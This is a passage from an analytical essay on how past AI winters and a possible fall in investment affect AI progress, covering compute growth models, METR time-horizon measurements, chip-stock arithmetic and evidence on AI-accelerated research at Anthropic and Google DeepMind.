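Some of Grace's other examples come from the middle of the second winter. One is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations, a pure case of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described. João Marques-Silva collected the times that the best programs needed for particular problems. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. In 2001, there was another that no program could solve within 3,000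 seconds. Marques-Silva chose the examples to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear which computers ran them, so they show only what was possible.

Parsing also improved quickly. Reported accuracy rose from between 60% and 77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, just as statistical methods were taking over, then took until 2005 to reach 92%. The exact gains are uncertain because researchers used different test sentences in different years. Still, the largest jump came within five years of the collapse of the Lisp-machine market.

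These records probably overstate progress in AI as a whole. Grace advises treating many of the estimates as optimistic, and adds that abilities that are easy to measure may improve faster than others. Few of the series go back before 1985, so they include almost nothing about the 1970s except in chess. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), which summarises the study, gives "low confidence" to its estimate of how much algorithms contributed.

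### Did the winters change the speed of research or its direction?

Nobody can observe a 1990s in which AI kept its funding, so it is hard to tell from this evidence whether the second winter slowed progress. It is easier to show that the winter changed which methods researchers used.

After the cuts and disappointments, DARPA's staff had to find out whether the research they funded was making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes their answer, the Common Task Framework. Organisers choose a prediction task and split a dataset in two. Researchers build their systems with one part, and the organisers test them on the other, using an agreed score and a public ranking. DARPA had enough money and authority to make this standard practice. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* traces an influential speech benchmark to a DARPA programme of this period, and also describes a shared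 collection of datasets that David Aha created as a graduate student.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* credits the framework with helping to move AI from symbolic methods to machine learning. This makes sense because researchers could make a program with handwritten rules look impressive by choosing the examples for a demonstration, but they could not do so with test data they had never seen. Methods that learned from large amounts of data did well on such tests. Machine learning still depends on this kind of testing, which became a habit partly because sponsors had stopped believing researchers' promises.

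Testing also had a drawback. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with researchers who work on language. Senior researchers remembered early DARPA grants as "patient money" that required no particular results. One said the agency's attitude became "show me the metrics" under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001. Some participants regretted that ideas could no longer get funding if they did not score well immediately, and they blamed this for the retreat of neural networks until 2011. These are memories, and people who backed the method that eventually won have reason to feel that others held it back. Still, it is plausible that the tests that helped statistical methods replace handwritten rules also protected those methods from newer ones.

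The neglect of neural networks began long before the second winter. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an influential book on the limits of networks with a single layer of weights. In 1983, at the height of the expert-system boom, a leading AI textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, as Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM. By the mid-1990s, when AI was out of fashion, students were learning about them again. This suggests that the boom hurt neural networks more than the winter did, because it gave money and prestige to expert systems, a rival method.

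One episode suggests that the neglect delayed progress by several years. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students began applying neural networks to speech recognition at Microsoft. Within months they had matched a system the company had been developing for more than a decade. Large companies could presumably have tried this sooner.

However, computing power was also scarce. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network by Hinton and two of his students, won an image recognition competition with an error rate of about 15%, against 25% for other entrants. In an email that Grace quotes, LeCun called the method "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He attributed its success to a very efficient program for graphics chips, which let the team train the network in about a week on one machine.

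Neglect may well have delayed this result by several years, but a delay of decades is hard to believe. As a rough estimate, if the price of computing halves every two years, someone with ten times the money can do the same calculation six to seven years earlier. A company could easily have afforded ten times the cost of one machine for a week. Doing it twenty years earlier, in 1992, would have cost about a thousand times as much and required a very large collection of labelled images, which did not exist then.

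### Why cheap hardware sheltered progress

AI researchers in the 1990s depended on computers that other people had paid to develop. Businesses and households bought personal computers in huge numbers, and manufacturers competed to make them faster. AI was a tiny part of that market, so a collapse in AI funding had no noticeable effect on the price of computing.

The falling price of computing limited the harm that a budget cut could do. Suppose a laboratory spends a fixed sum *B* on computers each year, and the price of computing halves every two years. After *t* years, it can buy computing in proportion to *B* × 2^(*t*/2). If its budget is cut in half, the amount becomes *B* × 2^((*t*−2)/2). The laboratory stays two years behind where it would have been, but its computing power grows as fast as before. Its computing power would stay constant only if its budget kept halving every two years,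 which is roughly what Moravec thinks happened to the typical AI program between 1960 and 1990.

That fall stopped at about the worst point for funding. By 1990 researchers were moving to ordinary workstations and personal computers. They could hardly buy anything cheaper, so from then on every improvement in hardware gave them more power. Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, estimates that the power available to an AI program doubled every year after 1990 and reached several hundred MIPS by 1998. Researchers' own computers improved fastest while attendance at AI conferences was falling. Moravec connects the growth in power with the sudden success of programs that read text and recognised speech.

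The economist Robin Hanson questioned that connection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that everyone expected computing power to matter in chess, speech and image analysis. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields for that reason and worked on problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. Faster computers might do little for those problems. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both vast computing power and vast knowledge. He accepted that other obstacles would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines. Later results have favoured Moravec, since systems trained on large amounts of text acquire much of the knowledge that researchers once expected to enter by hand. But Hanson had a point about programs of the 1990s, and cheap hardware protected some branches of AI much better than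 others.

In his replies to Hanson, Moravec also explained why the protection came from general-purpose machines. Robotics researchers repeatedly tried to build cheap special-purpose computers for vision. Getting the hardware and software working usually took about five years, and by then an ordinary computer could do the job for less. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine, a specialised computer with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, and the workstation on his desk already provided 20. The makers of Lisp machines had lost their customers to the same kind of competition, but it benefited researchers who only wanted to run their programs.

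Long-run data on training compute are consistent with this picture. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the compute used to train important machine learning systems since 1952. It gives three figures for the doubling time before 2010: about 20 months in the summary, 18 months in the conclusion and 21.3 months in the table of results. The last fits the data best, since training compute rose from about 30,000 operations to about 200 trillion over 58 years, which is nearly 33 doublings, or one every 21 months. The difference matters because compute grows 100-fold in a decade if it doubles every 18 months, but about 50-fold if it doubles every 21.

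This estimate rests on only 19 systems, roughly one for every three years, and its statistical uncertainty runs from 17 to 29 months. Like the data on papers, it is too sparse to reveal a few bad years. Sevilla and colleagues also chose systems that had made an impact, which may be why they found steady growth where Moravec found none for ordinary AI programs. The overall rate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so researchers could have kept up with it while spending about the same amount on each important system. Growth since 2010 has been far faster, at 4.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of it to increased spending.

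## How a fall in spending would slow today's systems

Researchers in the 1990s could rely on falling computer prices for the extra compute they needed, but today's developers also depend on rising spending. If prices halve every two years, a fixed budget buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year, whereas training compute has recently grown 4.4-fold a year. Even without an AI winter, developers would lose most of that growth if spending stopped rising.

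### From money to better models

AI companies buy chips or rent them from cloud providers. Chips last for years, so the compute available today depends on several years of purchases. Companies use this compute to run existing models for customers, train new models, and test methods in experiments before using them in a large training run.

A budget cut would leave less compute for training, which would make the next model worse than it would have been. It would also leave less compute for experiments, so researchers could test fewer ideas, methods would improve more slowly, and later models would be worse too. Experiments could use more chips than training does. In one calculation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that training takes only a tenth of a developer's research compute, based on an Epoch AI analysis of OpenAI's spending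 in 2024.

### Why the time horizon would follow compute

Whitfill and colleagues describe both routes with two equations. The first is

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

where *Y* is the time horizon at 50% success, *C* is training compute and *A* measures how good the methods are. If *A* doubles, a training run gives the same result as a run with twice the compute and the old methods. *F* stands for whatever rule turns this "effective compute" into a time horizon, and the equation leaves that rule open.

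The second equation describes algorithmic progress:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

The left side is the speed at which methods improve, and *E* is experimental compute. The constants *λ* and *β* are positive. A larger *λ* means extra experiments help more, and a larger *β* means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as methods improve.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, which is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. As methods improve, the bottom of this fraction rises and pulls the growth rate down, unless experimental compute rises fast enough to compensate. The growth rate is steady only when top and bottom grow equally fast, which happens when

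growth rate of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth rate of *E*

If experimental compute stopped growing, researchers would still find better methods, but the growth rate of *A* would drift down towards zero.

The remaining step is to find out what kind of rule *F* is. From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates. Under these equations, that requires a 1% rise in effective compute to lengthen the horizon by the same percentage every time. *F* is then a power law, *Y* = *k* × (*AC*)^*γ*, with fixed numbers *k* and *γ*. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate *g*, combining the steps gives

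growth rate of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*

Everything in front of *g* is constant, so growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues put *γ* at about 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for *λ*/*β* from earlier work on OpenAI. With these numbers, doubling training compute alone lengthens the horizon by 37%. Doubling both training and experimental compute lengthens it by about 85% once the extra experiments have produced better methods.

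The steady growth that reveals the form of *F* also makes the second equation hard to check. While compute grows at a constant rate, the trends look the same whether methods improve because of more experiments or simply as time passes. If time were the cause, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter. The proportional result therefore depends on the assumption that experiments drive the improvement, which the historical trends cannot confirm.

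### Tests on two families of models

The claim that *F* is a power law is easier to test. Within a family of models built with the same methods, each doubling of training compute should lengthen the time horizon by the same percentage. On a graph with logarithmic scales, each family should form a straight line, and the lines for different families should be parallel.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two open-weight model families whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks. They ran Llama directly on tasks from METR, the nonprofit that developed the time-horizon measure. These runs were less careful than METR's usual ones.

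The 30 data points lay close to parallel lines. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, one shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. But the largest models gained less from extra compute than the power law predicts.

One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text. The largest model may have had too little text for its size, wasting some of the compute. Whitfill and colleagues replaced the actual compute with an estimate of what an ideally balanced training run would have needed for the same result. The shared slope then explained 94.9% of the variation, though some levelling remained.

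If each doubling of compute brings a smaller gain than the last, a fall in compute growth would slow progress more, because reaching a given horizon would take more doublings and each would come later. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for these shrinking gains, their estimated delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

These tests cover about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but only two families of models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider them decisive. The tests also concern only training compute, so they provide no evidence that algorithmic progress depends on the number of experiments.

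### A projection from OpenAI's plans

In September 2025, The Information reported OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030. Whitfill and colleagues converted the dollars into compute, assuming that chips would keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate. Under these forecasts, OpenAI's compute would grow at about its historical pace until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

If the old trend continued, AI agents would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2029. With OpenAI's planned compute, they would reach it in 2033. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

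A slowdown delays distant goals more because more of the progress toward them is still to come when it begins. If the growth rate halves in 2028, a goal that the old trend would have reached in 2029 arrives in 2030, one year late, and a goal due in 2032 arrives in 2036, four years late. Agents reach any given task length at 80% success later than at 50%, so a slowdown delays the 80% goals more.

The projected slowdown comes entirely from slower growth in compute. OpenAI was not planning to cut spending, so the slowdown would happen without an AI winter.

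### What METR has measured since

The seven-month doubling time in these calculations is out of date. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, using 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. Measured from 2019, the time horizon still doubled every 196 days, or a little over six months. Measured from 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and from 2024, every 89 days.

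Part of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

Models outgrew this set of tasks as they improved. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update includes much longer tasks, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6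 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

If that is its horizon at 50% success, and a month of work is about 167 hours, a one-month horizon is two doublings away. At the current pace, agents would reach it in mid-2027. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, they would reach it in early 2028, earlier than the 2029 date that Whitfill and colleagues got by continuing the old trend. Their dates therefore look too late, although this alone does not refute the link between compute growth and horizon growth.

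The acceleration does weaken one of their starting points, since they inferred the form of *F* from constant growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared trends on four measures. On three, the best fit was a jump followed by growth two to three times faster for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth showed no acceleration.

Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers began spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January estimates, treats this as a temporary boost and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute budgets and can no longer grow faster than they do. The November figure shows little sign of that slowdown, but the forecast period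 runs through 2027.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically scored tests exaggerate how much agents can do at work and how fast that is growing, citing OpenAI's internal data. In that data, the length of tasks that agents handle at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A rough curve through these four numbers puts the 50% horizon at just under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. On this work the horizon was hours rather than a week, but it was growing faster than the old trend of doubling every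 seven months.

### Methods that need large amounts of compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor in a small training run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that for the most important improvements, the factor depends on the size of the run.

Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate by Anson Ho and others that better methods cut the compute language models needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most changes made a difference of less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together gave a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 from multiplying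 their separate effects.

Next they compared two designs at several sizes. Before 2017, language models often used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a text one piece at a time. Today's models use the transformer, which can relate all the pieces of a passage to one another at once. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

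Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the 2023 value on the average trend for notable models. At that scale, they estimate, an early form of the transformer was 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. Better balancing a network's size with the amount of text it learns from added a further factor of 3.7, and also helped more at larger scales. With smaller improvements included, the total gain was about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the better balance, the two changes that depended on scale, made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of about 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would bring in ten years.

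This makes "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for part of what people have measured. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models with one unchanged modern design, each trained with more compute than the last. The series appears to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but it gains nothing when compared with ordinary transformers. If compute stopped growing, the 63% gain would disappear even if researchers kept inventing at the same rate.

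A fall in investment could also make new methods harder to find. An idea that would be very valuable in a large training run may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a cheap experiment, so researchers with smaller budgets would be more likely to discard it. But a developer with the same chips could still train its current models as efficiently as before.

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million weights, so the estimate of 352 requires a huge extrapolation. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference between the designs is 25% larger or smaller, but the exact multiples are uncertain. The study stops in 2023, leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning, and has no experiments of its own on better training data. If most of the recent gains came from improvements that work equally well at every scale, a fall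 in compute growth would slow progress less than these results suggest.

### Yearly purchases and the installed stock

A 50% fall in spending would not cut compute by 50%, because companies would keep the chips they already have.

Suppose the installed AI chips can do 100 units of computing, that this total has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and that 20% of the old chips go out of use each year. A year ago the total was 40 units. Eight of those were retired, leaving 32, so companies must have bought 68 to reach 100. Suppose also that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as it did the year before.

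Now suppose spending halves. Half the money would have bought 34 units last year, but better chips raise this to 47.6. Of the existing 100 units, 80 remain in use. The stock therefore rises to 127.6 units, even though spending has fallen enough to meet the investment threshold for an AI winter.

This growth is still much slower than before. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 100 to 127.6 is about 27% as large as a 2.5-fold rise. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, a doubling time of seven months becomes about 26 months, and the current doubling time of 3.6 months becomes about 13 or 14 months.

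What happens next depends on whether spending stays down. The table shows the same stock over three years, with the horizon's doubling time starting at seven months.

| Spending | Stock after 1 year | Stock after 2 years | Stock after 3 years | Doubling time in year 1 | Doubling time in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continues to grow 79% a year** | 250 | 625 | 1,563 | 7 months | 7 months |
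| **Stays at last year's level** | 175 | 273 | 405 | 11 months | 16 months |
| **Halves once, then stays there** | 128 | 169 | 228 | 26 months | 21 months |
| **Halves every year** | 128 | 135 | 132 | 26 months | No growth |

If spending halves once and stays at the lower level, the stock's growth slowly recovers toward 40% a year, the rate at which chips improve, and the doubling time approaches 19 months. But the stock doesn't catch up. After three years it is about a seventh of what it would have been had the boom continued, and smaller than the boom would have made it in one year.

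Growth also slows seriously if spending stays level. By the third year the doubling time is 16 months, not far from the 21 months it reaches if spending halves. Much of the slowdown therefore comes from the end of rapid growth in spending rather than from the fall itself. For compute to shrink in the first year, spending would have to fall by almost four-fifths, or chips would have to leave use much faster than in the example. If spending halved every year, compute would start to shrink in the third year.

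The result depends heavily on how much chips improve. If a dollar bought only as much computing as the year before, a halved budget would add 34 units instead of 47.6. The stock would rise to 114, and the doubling time would be about 49 months. In a real winter, unsold chips might also become cheaper, which would help any developer that still had money.

### Delays, customers and research staff

In both the equations and the example, a cut takes effect immediately. In practice, a company has to install chips, run experiments and train a model before anyone can measure a change in ability. Models would keep benefiting for a while from chips ordered before the cut, and a recovery in spending would also take time to show. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge such a delay but do not estimate it.

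The equation for algorithmic progress contains another delay, because the growth of *A* takes time to settle at its new rate when experimental compute starts to grow more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay because the gap to the new rate halves within months at recent rates of compute growth. But the adjustment slows as compute growth falls, and it would take almost four times as long in the example with a single halving. If *λ* and *β* are both 1, and the stock keeps growing at its first-year rate, the doubling time after one year would be about 16 months rather than 26. The first year or two of a winter could therefore look fairly mild in tests of AI systems, even if a large slowdown was coming.

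Companies can also move compute between uses. Suppose half of the 100 units had been used for research and the rest to serve customers. If a company short of cash shifted chips to paying customers, and research kept only 40% of the 127.6 units, research compute would rise only from 50 units to 51, and progress from compute would almost stop. If customers were leaving instead, research might get 60%, or nearly 77 units, and the doubling time would be about 15 months. So a loss of investors and a loss of customers could have opposite effects on research, even if chip purchases fell by the same amount.

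A company could keep its training runs growing by shifting research compute from experiments to training. If training takes a tenth of research compute, doubling that share to a fifth would cut experiments by only about 11%. With *γ* at 0.454, the next model's horizon would be about 37% longer without any new chips. A company can do this only a few times before it runs out of experiments to cut, but the shift could hide the effect of a budget freeze for one or two generations of models.

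The most disputed assumption is that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes both. They gave labour a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute a weight of 0.33, and assumed that staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Staff would make more difference in the example, where compute growth falls much further. If companies kept hiring at that rate, the doubling time after a halving of spending would be about 17 months instead of 26. If methods improved at their old rate whatever happened to compute, it would be about 11 months. But Whitfill and colleagues argue that hiring and chip purchases depend on the same investment, so a company that halves its spending on chips will probably stop expanding its staff. That makes the longer doubling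 times more likely than they would be if hiring continued at the same rate.

Recent evidence from Anthropic counts against a strict link between progress and training compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the company's progress since October 2025. Its main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, was that scores on a broad index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

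Progress can therefore speed up without faster growth in training compute. But Anthropic's compute was not being cut, so the result does not show that progress would survive a fall in that growth. The result also covers only one company, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding of no significant evidence that a lack of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but METR was judging a company that investors are still funding.

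In a survey, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Taken literally, these answers mean that researchers would miss a given percentage of their compute more than the same percentage of their colleagues, whereas the weights of 0.67 for labour and 0.33 for compute make labour twice as important. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence about the effects of a real cut, but they give no reason to think that researchers would find it easier to lose compute than colleagues.

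## What could keep progress going after a fall in investment

If investment fell, the data centres that companies had already built would remain. By the time a data centre opens, its owner has spent most of the money, and the remaining costs are mainly electricity, staff and repairs. If the owner goes bankrupt, a buyer who gets the site cheaply can rent out the chips at prices too low to have repaid the original cost. Similarly, after 2001, failed telecommunications companies' fibre-optic networks sold for a small fraction of what they had cost.

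Chips don't last as long as fibre. If 20% of the remaining chips go out of use each year, about half are gone after three years. The buildings and power connections last longer and would make a later recovery cheaper.

A sale also adds no compute to the industry as a whole, though a company that bought the chips of a failed rival of equal size would double its own stock. When compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as in the last section's example, it doubles every nine months. The purchase would therefore replace only nine months of lost growth, and the company could not repeat it often.

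### Models that laboratories have not released

Developers also have finished models that they have not released to customers. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered three of these. According to The Indian Express, training ended in July 2026 for the first, in August or September for the second, and in September or October for the third. The July model was still unreleased when METR published the assessment on November 5. If Anthropic had stopped training new models that day, it could still have released better models to its customers.

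This reserve probably amounts to months of progress rather than years. It also means that public tests reveal changes of pace late. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR included the internal models. A slowdown inside a laboratory could stay hidden from the public in the same way.

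### Better methods on the same chips

The equation for algorithmic progress gives a rough idea of how quickly improvement would slow if compute stopped growing. Suppose better methods have been doubling the value of each unit of compute every year. If experimental compute then stays flat and *β* is 1, the next doubling takes about 17 months and the one after that about 35. After three years, each unit of compute would be about three times as valuable as at the start, instead of eight times. If training compute also stayed flat, the time horizon would be only about two-thirds longer.

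This may be too optimistic, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable past improvements worked best in large training runs. However, the formula describes researchers who continue along the same path. In the 1990s, some researchers took the loss of faith in expert systems as a chance to develop different methods, although those took many years to produce results.

### Governments and makers of open-weight models

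Governments could replace some of the lost money. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that the US Department of Energy planned nine supercomputers at three national laboratories. The largest of those at Argonne, called Solstice, would have 100,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

These machines are large for public science, but their cost is small compared with private spending. At $50,000 per GPU, including the building and the network, a system like Solstice would cost $5 billion. If large technology companies' annual investment fell by half from the $364 billion expected in 2025, a government would have to pay for about 36 such systems a year to replace the missing $182 billion. The Department of Energy is also sharing the cost with technology companies, which might pull out in a winter. Governments do not always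 step in when companies withdraw. For example, DARPA cut its AI funding in the same year that the Lisp-machine market collapsed. State money is more likely to keep research groups and some large experiments going than to keep the frontier moving at its recent pace.

Makers of open-weight models could keep progress going because they work in several countries and depend on different investors. They can also catch up more easily than the leaders can advance, because they can learn from the leaders' published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models.

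Open-weight developers can follow the leaders, but they may not be able to advance the frontier alone. If the leaders stopped improving, followers six months behind who kept their pace would catch up in six months and then have to find the next improvements themselves. Their success would depend mostly on their own budgets, which a global winter would also reduce.

### AI that does AI research

AI systems could offset a loss of money more fully if they took over the work of AI researchers, such as writing code, choosing experiments and finding out why a training run went wrong. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff used chatbots between 2023 and 2025 for short pieces of code, which they copied into their editors. Coding agents then began to write and edit files on their own. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and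 builds its successor without human help.

METR's assessment is the most detailed outside evidence of how this has affected the pace of progress. METR found that the pace had nearly doubled on well-defined tasks relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

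The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", changed its predictions five days after METR's report came out. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. By then, under their definition, a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

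They reached these dates by several routes:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
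| Run the group's full model, keeping only the cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on recent data from a single company. The full model had also failed to predict those data. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues have not settled on an explanation for the error.

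Their forecasts have moved in both directions. At the end of 2025 the group postponed its dates, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke of "around 2030", as The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved the dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It is reasonable to update a forecast on new evidence, but a date that moves this much in a year is a poor basis for a fixed plan. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi accepts that progress is speeding up but still puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

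### How strong the evidence of a speed-up is

The estimate of a doubled pace depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's figures range from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the present pace look faster. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much models have improved at other work.

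Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Even the full evidence would not have settled everything, since METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

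A month earlier, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had come to a different conclusion about Google, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The company based this partly on a survey of 12 senior staff and partly on an internal index built from 92 tests. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the index rose by 0.091 points per month before April 1, 2026 and 0.118 after, but this 30% increase was not statistically significant. The Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

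By then, AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88% of code changes. They also remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems. AI can therefore write most of the code and still have little effect on the overall pace of progress.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave a more enthusiastic account than the report. At a round table on Argon the same month, he said the company was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement and that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. According to iXBT, he cited the Flash models that Google had released before Argon as evidence.

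These statements conflict less than they seem to. A 30% speed-up that is not yet statistically significant could still be real, and it falls at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. Brin described a company that was only starting on this path. But he was an executive speaking at a round table, whereas the report had measurements. So the evidence for a large speed-up is fairly good for Anthropic and weak for Google DeepMind.

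### Whether automated research could replace lost money

How much AI could help research during a winter depends mainly on what limits that research. AI can supply the missing labour if a laboratory has too few people to write code and think of ideas, but if the laboratory already has more ideas than its chips can test, extra labour only adds to the backlog.

The version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues that includes labour can be written as

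*R* = *L*^0.67 × *E*^0.33

where *R* is research effort, *L* is labour and *E* is experimental compute, each measured against what it would have been if the boom had continued. Here extra labour can always make up for missing experiments. A less forgiving formula with the same weights is

*R* = 1 / (0.67/*L* + 0.33/*E*)

With this formula, *R* cannot exceed *E*/0.33, however large *L* becomes. The table applies both formulas to the example in which spending halves once and then stays level. It shows how much labour a company would need to keep research effort at the level it would have reached if the boom had continued.

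| Years after the cut | Experimental compute, as a share of the boom level | Labour needed, first formula | Labour needed, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 51% | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| **2** | 27% | 1.9 times | No amount is enough |
| **3** | 15% | 2.6 times | No amount is enough |

Under the second formula, research effort would fall to 82% of the boom level in the second year and 44% in the third, even with unlimited labour. Automation would soften the slowdown but not prevent it. These figures cover only the search for better methods. Training runs would also be smaller, so a company would need even more labour to keep its models improving at the old pace.

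We cannot tell from the speed-up at Anthropic which formula is closer to the truth. The estimates in the last section attribute about half of progress to better methods and half to greater training compute. If overall progress is 1.7 times as fast and compute is growing as before, methods must be improving about 2.4 times as fast. This is why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold speed-up much more important than a 1.7-fold rise in staff productivity. If methods improve in proportion to research effort, labour must be nearly four times as productive under the first formula and nearly eight times under the second. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which is more than either formula requires. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by as much.

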